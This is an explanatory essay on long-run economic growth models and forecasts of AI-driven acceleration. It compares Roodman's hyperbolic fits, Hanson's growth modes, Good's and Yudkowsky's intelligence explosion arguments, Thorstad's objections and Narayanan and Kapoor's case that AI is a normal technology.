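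Both figures are valid only if the equation is right and continues to hold, so neither measures how likely an explosion is in the real world. The same condition applies to Roodman's 95% range for 2047, plus or minus 16 years, which reflects only uncertainty about where the median lies, given imperfect data. The paper dates from June 2020, and although Roodman posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, its data still end in 2019.

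Roodman's median date moves moderately when he changes the output data. Cutting the oldest figures by nearly two-thirds, and later ones by progressively less, shifts it only to 2050. Adding estimates that go back to one million BCE gives 2041, or 2060 if he also uses yearly instead of ten-yearly figures after 1950. Replacing output with population moves the date further, to 2175, which Roodman attributes to the worldwide fall in birth rates.

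### How an explosion can become a collapse

Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally, and his simulation with natural resources shows how a take-off could end in a crash instead.

He gives the imaginary economy a large initial stock of resources, which nature renews by 0.1% a year and production uses up. For most of the simulation, output is small, so renewal exceeds use and the stock slowly grows. This extra input brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years. When output begins to climb steeply, resource use climbs with it, but renewal still depends only on the size of the stock. Use overtakes renewal, the stock plunges, and since nothing can be produced without resources, output falls towards zero.

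Investment and depletion rates stay fixed throughout, so nobody in the simulated economy responds to the shortage by switching to another source of energy or spending more on cleaning up. Roodman therefore treats the collapse as a possibility that a growth model should allow for, and hopes that it is unrealistic. The simulation also shows that a model with accelerating growth can match the historical record without predicting infinite output, so the common objection that infinite output is absurd isn't enough to dismiss all such models.

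### Why the loop weakened

A loop that runs through births can speed up only while extra output leads to extra people. Kremer includes the end of this process in the fuller version of his model, where population takes time to respond to income. Technology improves faster as population grows, but people can have children only so quickly, so technology eventually pulls ahead and income rises above subsistence. While incomes are low, the extra income means more surviving children. At higher incomes fertility falls, for reasons Kremer takes from earlier research: parents' time becomes more valuable, women's wages rise, and families spend more on educating each child. Population growth therefore stops accelerating because people become richer, without famine or any outside limit.

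World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. In Slate Star Codex's *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled, because the world economy's doubling time had been getting shorter for thousands of years and stopped doing so around then. He argues that industrial societies put their extra output into machines and higher incomes instead of more people. A tractor lets one farmer do the work of many, but "tractors can't invent things", so the number of potential inventors no longer rose in step with output. Alexander credits most of the post's ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

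The year 1960 is only approximate. Von Foerster's formula gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, and Kremer's table has 5.3 billion, so the actual population was still above the curve thirty years later. But the growth rate had already fallen below the formula's. Population grew by 1.8% a year during the 1980s, when the formula required about 2.4%. World population may also be the wrong measure, since most new technology comes from a few rich countries. Alexander accepts that population growth in these countries slowed before the world's did, and suggests that Britain left the accelerating path around 1900.

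The fertility explanation doesn't require any change in how research works. Kremer shows this with one set of parameter values, in which φ is 0.4 and total research rises slightly faster than population. When population depends on output, these values give a B of 1, as in his historical data. When population grows at a steady 1% a year, the same values make technology improve at a steady 2% a year, roughly as in modern times. He chose the values to fit both periods, so the match isn't independent evidence, but it shows that one theory of invention can cover both.

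Kremer's numbers also imply slower future growth than Alexander's essay does. Alexander expects growth to continue at a constant rate if population levels off, which is true when φ is 1. When φ is below 1, a constant number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage improvements, and growth gradually fades. Countries have been putting this off by training a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share can't rise above 100%.

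### What AI would have to do

Rich societies turn some of their output into research by paying researchers, but researchers' salaries tend to rise with everyone else's. If a country's income per person doubles and it spends the same share on research, it can hire about as many researchers as before, because each one costs twice as much. Population limits the number of researchers however rich the country becomes.

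AI could remove this limit. If a computer program can do a researcher's work, then spending more on computers produces more research. Alexander thinks this would restart hyperbolic growth, even if the AI systems were not much more intelligent than people, at least until some other bottleneck appeared. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion, if the long-run pattern continues.

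The claim depends on AI systems replacing researchers rather than helping them. In a reply to a reader, Alexander explains that an AI tool might double one scientist's progress, but giving that scientist a second copy would not triple it. Such tools raise the level of research once. The loop is restored only if the amount of research keeps rising with spending.

Even then, growth need not accelerate. Suppose a society spends a fixed share of its output on AI researchers, each of which costs a fixed amount to run, while its other workers and equipment stay the same. Output then rises in proportion to technology, and so does the number of AI researchers. Under Jones's rule, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^φ, so B equals φ. Growth is hyperbolic if φ is 0.4, exponential if φ is 0, and slows down if φ is below 0. Growth accelerates more easily if extra output also buys more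 equipment and more AI workers outside research. Roodman's imaginary economy, where every input grows, has a B of 0.5 even though its φ is 0. Falling computing costs would also help, since the same money would buy more researchers every year. Whether AI research can be scaled up in this way is an empirical question.

The historical trend is little help in dating any of this. For most of the period covered by Roodman's data, extra output led to extra people, but that link has since broken. In giving a median year of 2047, he effectively assumes that a feedback of similar strength still operates. If AI is to replace that link, a forecaster first needs a separate estimate of when AI systems will be able to do researchers' work, which the history of population and output can't provide.

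## The case for sudden breaks: growth modes and the intelligence explosion

When Roodman plots gross world product on logarithmic axes, with time counted back from 2050, the points fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle undulations". The economist Robin Hanson treats those revolutions as the main events. In his account, the world economy grows at a steady percentage rate for a very long time, then switches fairly quickly to a rate more than a hundred times faster. Other writers, beginning with the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, expect a break because machines will become able to design better machines. On either view, the recent trend is a poor guide to growth after the break.

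### Three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses the economic historian Brad De Long's estimates of world product, but replaces the oldest figures with newer ones based on genetic evidence, which suggests a population of about 10,000 two million years ago.

Hanson's first model was a plain sum of economies, each growing at its own constant rate. Take a hunting economy and a farming economy that exist side by side. While farming is tiny, total output grows at the hunters' pace. Because farming grows faster, it eventually makes up most of the total, which then grows at the farmers' pace. With four such terms, Hanson matched his 54 data points with an average error of 1.8%. The best hyperbolic curve missed by 10% on average and reached infinity in 2004, though some of the gap in accuracy is unsurprising because the curve had fewer adjustable parameters.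 But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no recognisable era. It seemed to be needed only because the Industrial Revolution took longer than a plain sum allows.

He therefore tried a formula in which each switch can be fast or slow:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the older mode's output, y is the newer mode's, and a sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. If a is 1, the total is x + y. If a is very large, the total almost equals the larger mode's output, so the switch is almost instant. The total's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the newer mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). As a approaches zero, the switch takes longer and longer, because that weight stays near one-half even when one mode is much larger than the other.

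With this formula, three modes were enough, and the average error was 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of world product | Value of a for the switch into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | not given |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

Hanson interprets the parameter *a* as a measure of rivalry between the modes. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced hunting abruptly. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farms. The switch from farming to industry was therefore gradual, and on his figures it was only half complete in 2020. He uses this incomplete switch to reconcile an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years with a world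 economy that was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote.

Farming grew about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, by these two numbers gives a forecast doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks for the next mode. Hanson gets a third value, 2.1 weeks, by treating the growth of animal brains over the past 550 million years as an earlier mode.

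He is much less sure when this would happen. If the industrial mode lasted as many doublings of world product as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the growth that occurs while a mode dominates moves the dates to 2067 and 2075.

### How much the fit can support

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The four-term sum then forecast 35-fold growth in world product over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode formula, which he prefers, forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the switch to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years.

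Growth in the two decades after he wrote was well below what his formula predicted. With his figures, the formula puts the world economy's doubling time at about 14 years in 2000 and under 13 by 2019, so output should have grown about 2.7-fold over the period, but it only doubled. This shortfall casts doubt on the 6.3-year figure from which he derives his forecast of a doubling time of weeks.

A slower industrial mode doesn't make the forecast much less extreme. Hanson restated the argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), this time with a 15-year doubling time for industry and past speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold. Those numbers imply a next doubling time between three weeks and three months. (He gives a week to a month, which fits the older 6.3-year figure better.)

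His choice of formula matters far more. In the four-term sum, which fits the data almost as well, one of the past speed-ups is less than fourfold, and the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. The "remarkably precise" agreement between 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks therefore depends on a formula he chose partly because it removed an awkward term. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), an early announcement of the work, had given a range of one month to four years. In the December 2000 version's abstract, Hanson (2000) writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

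The sample also has only two transitions between economic modes, or three if brains are included, which is too few to estimate with much confidence how widely such jumps vary. Someone has to decide, too, which of the thousands of changes in economic history count as transitions.

Roodman raises a different problem. In Hanson's sum, the growth processes behind farming and industry were already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too low to measure. Farming doubles every 909 years, so going back that far means halving it about 2,200 times, which makes the farming sector much smaller than an atom. Hanson suggests a more plausible mechanism, in which a new mode can't start until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. But then the exponentials describe each mode only after it has begun, and a forecaster would need to know the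 threshold to predict when the next one will start.

Even within a mode, growth may not occur at a steady percentage rate. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts, not constant percentages, across countries and periods. Productivity is only one component of world product, so this doesn't refute Hanson's modes, but it suggests that their constant doubling times are approximations.

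Roodman points out that Hanson's model of successive jumps would also produce a singularity, as the hyperbolic curve does, if the revolutions continued. Suppose the next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and lasts for nine doublings, roughly as many as the earlier ones. It would end after about 21 weeks. Another 144-fold speed-up would cut the doubling time to under three hours, so the following mode would last a day, and the one after that about ten minutes. If the pattern continued, infinitely many modes would fit into five months. Hanson, however, calls an infinite series of modes unreasonable and expects growth to hit physical limits within a few decades of the next jump.

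So Roodman and Hanson differ less about how fast growth will eventually become than about how much warning there will be. On Roodman's curve, with his B of 0.55, growth reaches 10% a year about 18 years before the blow-up, while on Hanson's, growth can stay at ordinary rates until a few years before the economy is doubling in weeks.

### Why machine labour would start the next mode

The historical table doesn't mention AI. Hanson brings it in by asking which innovation could speed up a whole economy, and in his 2008 article he rules out most candidates. In rich countries, farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small part of the economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them raises total output only a little. He applies the same reasoning to advanced nanotechnology, which would make cheaper the equipment used in manufacturing, less than 10% of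 US output. Human labour is different, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages.

Machines have replaced workers for centuries without causing an explosion. Hanson argues that this is because machines do some tasks better than others. He pictures machine ability as water slowly rising over a landscape of tasks. Each task it covers makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages generally go up. If the water reaches a wide plateau of tasks that need about the same ability, a small further rise covers most of the economy at once.

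Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Factories can produce machine workers much faster than families can raise and educate human ones. The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so machine workers would become steadily cheaper. And a larger computer industry would improve computers faster still. Hanson expected the first such workers to be software copies of scanned human brains, but companies have instead built their most capable systems by training neural networks. His economic argument doesn't depend on the method, and it only requires machines to do most important mental work about as well as people, not to become more intelligent than them.

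### Good's argument

Good's argument, by contrast, depends on machines becoming more intelligent. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
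4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is fairly secure. People designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design a better machine. The fourth step also assumes that the improvements do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next, and that each generation does not take too long.

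Good's premises are true in both of the following cases, but only the first is an intelligence explosion. Suppose every machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself. Capability then rises about a thousandfold in 73 generations, which takes less than a year and a half if each generation takes a week, but most of a human lifetime if each takes a year. Now suppose the first gain is 10%, the next is 9%, and each later gain is nine-tenths of the one before. Every machine is still better than its designer, but capability never exceeds about 2.65 times its starting level.

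Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. None did, but his belief that such a machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up well.

### Why old trends may stop applying

Kurzweil also expects AI to improve AI, so people often treat his forecast and Good's as the same idea. In "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes accelerating change (Kurzweil), the event horizon (Vinge) and the intelligence explosion (Good and himself). He gives each school a moderate core claim and a strong claim.

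The three schools' core claims support one another: technology feeds on itself, human brains have produced all progress so far, and better minds could use their intelligence to improve themselves further. Their strong claims, however, tend to conflict. Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict when AI will arrive. Vinge's holds that nobody can predict the actions of a mind more intelligent than their own. The third holds that self-improvement will run away, at a speed set by transistors instead of neurons. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, therefore contradicts both Vinge's school and the third.

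The observation about human brains under Vinge's school also explains why an intelligence explosion could break a trend. Moore's law describes how fast chips were improved by human engineers, whose brains were much like those of people tens of thousands of years ago. If minds of another kind take over the work, the old doubling time is no longer good evidence about the new one.

This is a sound reason to distrust the extrapolation, but it doesn't show that progress would be faster, because the remaining problems may be harder by then. Fixed human ability also doesn't imply a fixed pace of progress, since growth sped up enormously while brains stayed much the same.

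Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Call the average number k. If k is below one, each improvement that humans make leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in total, counting the original, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is one or above, the total grows without limit until something outside the process stops it. AI could speed up its own development a great deal without causing an explosion, as long as k stays below one.

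### One system or a whole economy

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI systems could improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". Both expected AI to change the world faster than anything in recorded history, but they disagreed about where the gains would build up.

Hanson expected advances in AI to spread through the economy. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this view to the Industrial Revolution, when many inventors improved many devices and each advance gave others something to build on. Yudkowsky thought one system might improve its own design so quickly, perhaps within weeks or hours, that nobody could copy it or catch up.

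Much of the disagreement depends on whether intelligence comes from many separate parts or a few general principles. Hanson argues in his 2008 article that complex devices have many parts, that greatly improving one part usually does little for the whole, and that most improvements come from builders and users rather than research laboratories. If intelligence is like this, an AI system needs thousands of separate improvements, and a developer does better to trade with others than to work alone. If intelligence depends on a few general principles, a single discovery could improve a system at almost everything, including finding the next discovery.

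Language models provide some support for each side. One general training method has improved many skills at once, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But Hanson's view fits better with the large amounts of hardware these gains have needed and with how close several companies have stayed to one another. None of this evidence settles what would happen if AI systems did most of the research.

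In his 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning intelligence used to produce more intelligence, as the central open problem. He also considers local and distributed explosions separately, which is useful because an explosion could occur across an entire industry without any one system getting far ahead.

### Chalmers's steps and Thorstad's objection

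The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument a more careful form. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) moves from human-level AI to "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human, and then to "AI++". *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) describes AI++ as vastly more intelligent, of the sort an explosion could produce. Each step holds unless a "defeater" prevents it. Chalmers is cautious about dates. In a reply to 26 commentaries, he claims only that superintelligent systems will exist "within centuries" if no defeater intervenes (Chalmers, 2012).

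The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece on the website of the technology-ethics institute IEET, objected that this exception makes the argument empty. If anything that stops AI counts as a defeater, Chalmers has said only that AI will arrive unless something stops it. In his reply, Chalmers refers to "certain specific defeating conditions". This is an improvement because readers can try to estimate how likely each condition is, but the argument can't yield a probability until someone does.

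Moving from AI+ to AI++ requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this assumption, gains stay at a steady 10% instead of shrinking. In support, he argues that a fairly small difference in ability allowed the computing pioneer Alan Turing to design a computer, while an average person could design nothing of importance.

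Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this argument far too weak. Turing worked at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case can't show that returns would hold up over many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also switches between intelligence and design ability, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still didn't design computers.

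Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that growth will continue for as long as an intelligence explosion requires. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown.

Good ideas tend to get harder to find. Regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of US research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. A single bottleneck can also limit a whole process. If engineers can't shorten a tenth of a program's running time, even unlimited improvement elsewhere makes it only ten times as fast. Physical limits eventually constrain progress, as they have for transistors. And exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings, protein folding and weather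 prediction.

The last of these is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the unit. On the chess rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad can fairly answer that people who predict a thousandfold increase in intelligence should say what unit they mean, and most of them don't.

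His point about ideas is stronger, but falling returns to research don't necessarily prevent acceleration. In Thorstad's own example, chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but Moore's law continued because companies used far more researchers and equipment. AI systems that do research could keep that effort growing, and models such as Roodman's allow growth to accelerate despite falling returns. Thorstad acknowledges these models but replies that even slowly falling returns compound over many rounds. Whether growth accelerates depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the falling returns.

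Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* partly answers the objection about bottlenecks. It describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production. If better software alone can't sustain an explosion, adding the other two loops might. But new chip factories take a long time to build, so an explosion that depended on them would be slower.

Thorstad's objections show that Good and Chalmers did not establish that growth would be sustained, and that a forecast of an explosion within days needs much more support than it has. But they leave open whether AI development would slow down soon after the human level. A hundredfold rise in the amount of research could matter enormously even if no single system became a hundred times as intelligent as a person.

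### What would come before a break

If Hanson is right, the next mode will begin inside the old economy, too small to affect total growth but already growing at its own pace. He suggests scientific journals as a possible precedent. Their number doubled about every 15 years from around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. An observer today would look for a sector whose output doubles within weeks or months and keeps doubling that fast as it grows. Sustained growth matters because, as Hanson notes, nearly all fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them.

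World output would give little warning. In Hanson's illustration of a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, growth in 2041 is 6% above its usual rate, or about 3.2% a year instead of 3%. The year before, the difference is too small to notice. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. Wages might not give much warning either, since they can keep rising until machines are able to do a large share of human work. Decades of ordinary growth are therefore compatible with Hanson's view but aren't evidence for it.

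Signs of an intelligence explosion should appear first in AI research, possibly while the rest of the economy looks normal. If k rose gradually from 0.5 to 0.9, researchers would see the effect of each human improvement grow from twofold to tenfold before any runaway began. They might see almost no warning if a new design pushed k past one in a single step. Measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research are therefore more informative about this kind of break than growth statistics. Yudkowsky's version also implies a widening gap between the leading system and its rivals, whereas Hanson would expect them to keep borrowing from one another. If Thorstad is right, AI development will resemble the history of chips, with research effort rising steeply and each gain requiring more work than the last.

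## The case that AI is a normal technology

A better AI system raises output only after someone turns it into a product and other people change how they work to use it. Writers who stress this class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet. Most of the economy uses such technologies, and their benefits depend on many further inventions. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity, which needed a grid and redesigned factories, and argues that AI will need redesigned business processes.

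The series of technologies in which Kurzweil places AI supports a much less dramatic forecast than his. Railways, electricity, cars and computers were enormous changes, yet together they only kept US output per person growing at a steady rate. If AI is another such technology, forecasters should expect it to do the same.

### Four stages with different speeds

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their median forecast is that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. The essay treats AI methods, the applications that developers build with them, and adoption as separate stages. In later work they split adoption in two, because people learn to use a product much faster than they reorganise a workplace around it. Narayanan's 2026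 keynote to the machine-learning conference ICML, *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares the stages for electricity and software.

| Stage | Electricity | AI in software development | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Principles of electromagnetism | Language models | Hardware, cost, new ideas |
| Applications | Electrical appliances | Coding agents | Testing in real conditions, unwritten knowledge |
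| Early adoption | Motors in place of steam engines | Programmers learning to work with agents | Habits and skills |
| Adaptation | Factories built around assembly lines | Perhaps software made for each team | Organisations, laws, social norms |

Research on methods can slow down when hardware is scarce or when researchers crowd around one popular idea. Narayanan and Kapoor rely least on these limits, and say their forecast would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

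Self-driving cars illustrate the second stage. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more road testing, which improved the driving further. That process took over two decades because a mistake on a public road can kill someone. In other kinds of work, much of what a system would need to learn isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the process in every industry and sometimes in every company.

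Tests before release can also mislead. Epic, which makes hospital software, built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it was partly detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

In his keynote, Narayanan adds that standard tests don't show how reliable an AI agent is, which matters to buyers. An agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks by itself, may complete 70% of its tasks because it always succeeds on the same 70%, or because it fails unpredictably on any of them. Both agents get the same score, but only the first is much use to a company. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage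 points.

Both men consider AI a major technology. In a July 2026 interview with Persuasion, Narayanan compared it to electricity and the industrial revolutions. In the keynote, he accepted that existing models are good enough to transform the economy, given a couple of decades for everything else to catch up.

Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution complicates the forecast of steady growth, because Hanson counts that revolution as one of only two jumps in the world economy's growth rate. If AI is on that scale, it could raise the growth rate permanently, even if it spreads slowly. The forecast therefore depends on AI being more like electricity than like industrialisation as a whole.

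### Why they reject "superintelligence"

Most singularity scenarios involve superintelligence, a term Narayanan and Kapoor think is too confused to use in forecasts. They doubt that anyone can place humans, animals and machines on a single scale of intelligence. They think AI's effects depend instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. To them, AI is another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between AI systems acting alone and people who use AI.

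Narayanan and Kapoor accept that computers have surpassed people at chess, where a person working with a computer can hardly do better than play the computer's move. But they think few important tasks are like chess. They think many are more like forecasting the weather a year ahead, where extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point, and that people are already close to that point.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer two predictions as tests: AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to an experiment in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. A system could therefore far surpass human fundraisers without refuting the prediction about persuasion.

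Scott Alexander objected that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that they were talking about people with training and tools, whose abilities keep improving. This answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't establish how many tasks resemble chess. No definition of intelligence can settle that in advance, because it depends on how AI systems perform at each task.

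Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about milestones is easier to accept. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they tend to define human-level AI by narrow skills. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in maths, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040. But GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on a bar exam, and its score was very weak evidence of whether it could practise law. Someone could correctly predict the date of such a milestone and still not know when the economy would change.

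### The dynamo and the factory

The main historical evidence comes from American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and reached about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster during the 1920s, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to electric motors.

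In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, and they gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This also meant new buildings, training, and ways of hiring and managing people. Narayanan applies the lesson to AI agents, which companies often promote as "drop-in replacements" for employees, much as factory owners first treated electric motors as drop-in replacements for steam engines.

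Some causes of the forty-year delay have no close equivalent today. Owners had little reason to scrap a steam-driven plant that still worked, and electricity was expensive until utilities expanded. An office, by contrast, can try a language model over its existing internet connection, but job descriptions, management habits and liability rules are harder to change. The delay is therefore a poor guide to how soon companies will start using AI, but a better one to how long they may take to reorganise around it.

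The economist Robert Gordon doubts that any later technology will match electricity's economic benefits. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was exceptional because its inventions changed most of daily life, and many of those changes, such as a household getting running water, can happen only once. Travel went from the horse to the jet and has hardly become faster since. He estimates that growth in US total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, averaged about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970 but only about 0.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Computers raised it for roughly a decade after 1994, and then it fell back.

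David and Gordon explain disappointing productivity figures in incompatible ways. David considers them normal in the early decades of a technology and a poor guide to its eventual value. Gordon thinks most of the gains from computing have already arrived and were small. An observer who reasoned like Gordon in 1910 would have dismissed electricity just before its gains arrived. Gordon's figures do show that an impressive invention needn't raise growth as much as earlier ones did, but they stop in 2014, so they can't show that AI will be equally disappointing.

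Tyler Cowen, another economist, expects "human bottlenecks" to limit AI's effect to raising economic growth from about 2% to about 2.5% a year, according to *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). At the higher rate, an economy doubles in 28 years instead of 35.

### Whether adoption is getting faster

If each technology spreads faster than the last, the forty years electricity took may be a poor guide to AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes this argument, saying that the internet spread faster than personal computers, smartphones faster than the internet, and AI faster than any earlier technology.

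Research on older technologies supports part of the claim. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. But a technology can arrive in a country without many people using it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2018) found that over two centuries, poor countries caught up somewhat with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them.

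Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction within rich countries. They discuss a study that found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers had reached 20% in three years. But a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot, and most people in the study used AI infrequently. They used it for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

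Both ends of that range imply that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI. If they used it for half of all working hours with the same benefit, productivity would rise by 12.5%. Over ten years, this would add about 1.2 percentage points a year to growth, which is a lot for a rich country but far below explosive growth. The 25% figure is based on the AI of 2024, and better systems could raise it.

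Many users also ignored the most capable models. Nearly a year after OpenAI began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, O'Reilly reported figures from Sam Altman showing that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day.

Later data has weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that ChatGPT's rapid early growth reflected curious early adopters. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, and they noted that a year later the number had apparently only doubled. But OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so growth continued long after the merely curious had tried it.

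### How much work AI has changed

Counts of users can also overstate how much people's work has changed. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors may well ask chatbots for second opinions more often now, since the systems have improved greatly.

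Programmers took up AI agents unusually early, but writing code is only part of their job. Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that the engineer can take responsibility for. He estimates coding and debugging made up only about a third of the work before AI, and argues that AI has not reduced the rest.

If he is right, the unchanged tasks limit the gain, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. Suppose AI makes coding and debugging three times as fast and the other tasks take as long as before. A project then takes about 78% as long, so the same people can finish about 29% more projects. Even if coding and debugging took no time, output would rise by only 50%. This limit would disappear if AI learned to do the deciding and delivering too.

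Narayanan and Kapoor would predict slow early effects, but so would people who hold other views. *AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early impacts don't make AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, since Hanson's next growth mode would also begin in an economy that looked ordinary.

### When AI developers are the users

AI laboratories can use their own products without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes how quickly the company's own work changed. Its staff wrote code themselves from 2021 to 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. Laboratory staff understand these tools unusually well and can often check a program by running it. If AI speeds up AI research enough, an intelligence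 explosion could start while most firms were still deciding what to use AI for.

Very capable systems might shorten the later stages as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the argument that such systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. An electric motor couldn't help redesign the factory around it, but an AI system that could do an engineer's or manager's work could at least help plan the reorganisation. New companies could also organise around AI from the start, with no old arrangements to undo.

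Narayanan replies that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are four separate developments, none of which implies the others. His main example is medical research, where clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and better laboratory software can't replace them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly separates faster improvement in models from economic effects, which depend on deployment and adoption.

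The example is convincing for medicine, but many activities, including software development, have no equivalent of a clinical trial. The reply also concerns economic effects, so it has little bearing on the singularity in Vinge's sense.

Narayanan therefore also needs his second argument, that AI systems are far from replacing AI researchers. He expects self-improvement to bring large gains in speed and efficiency, where a program can check the result, but not in creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", but describes its two case studies as early evidence.

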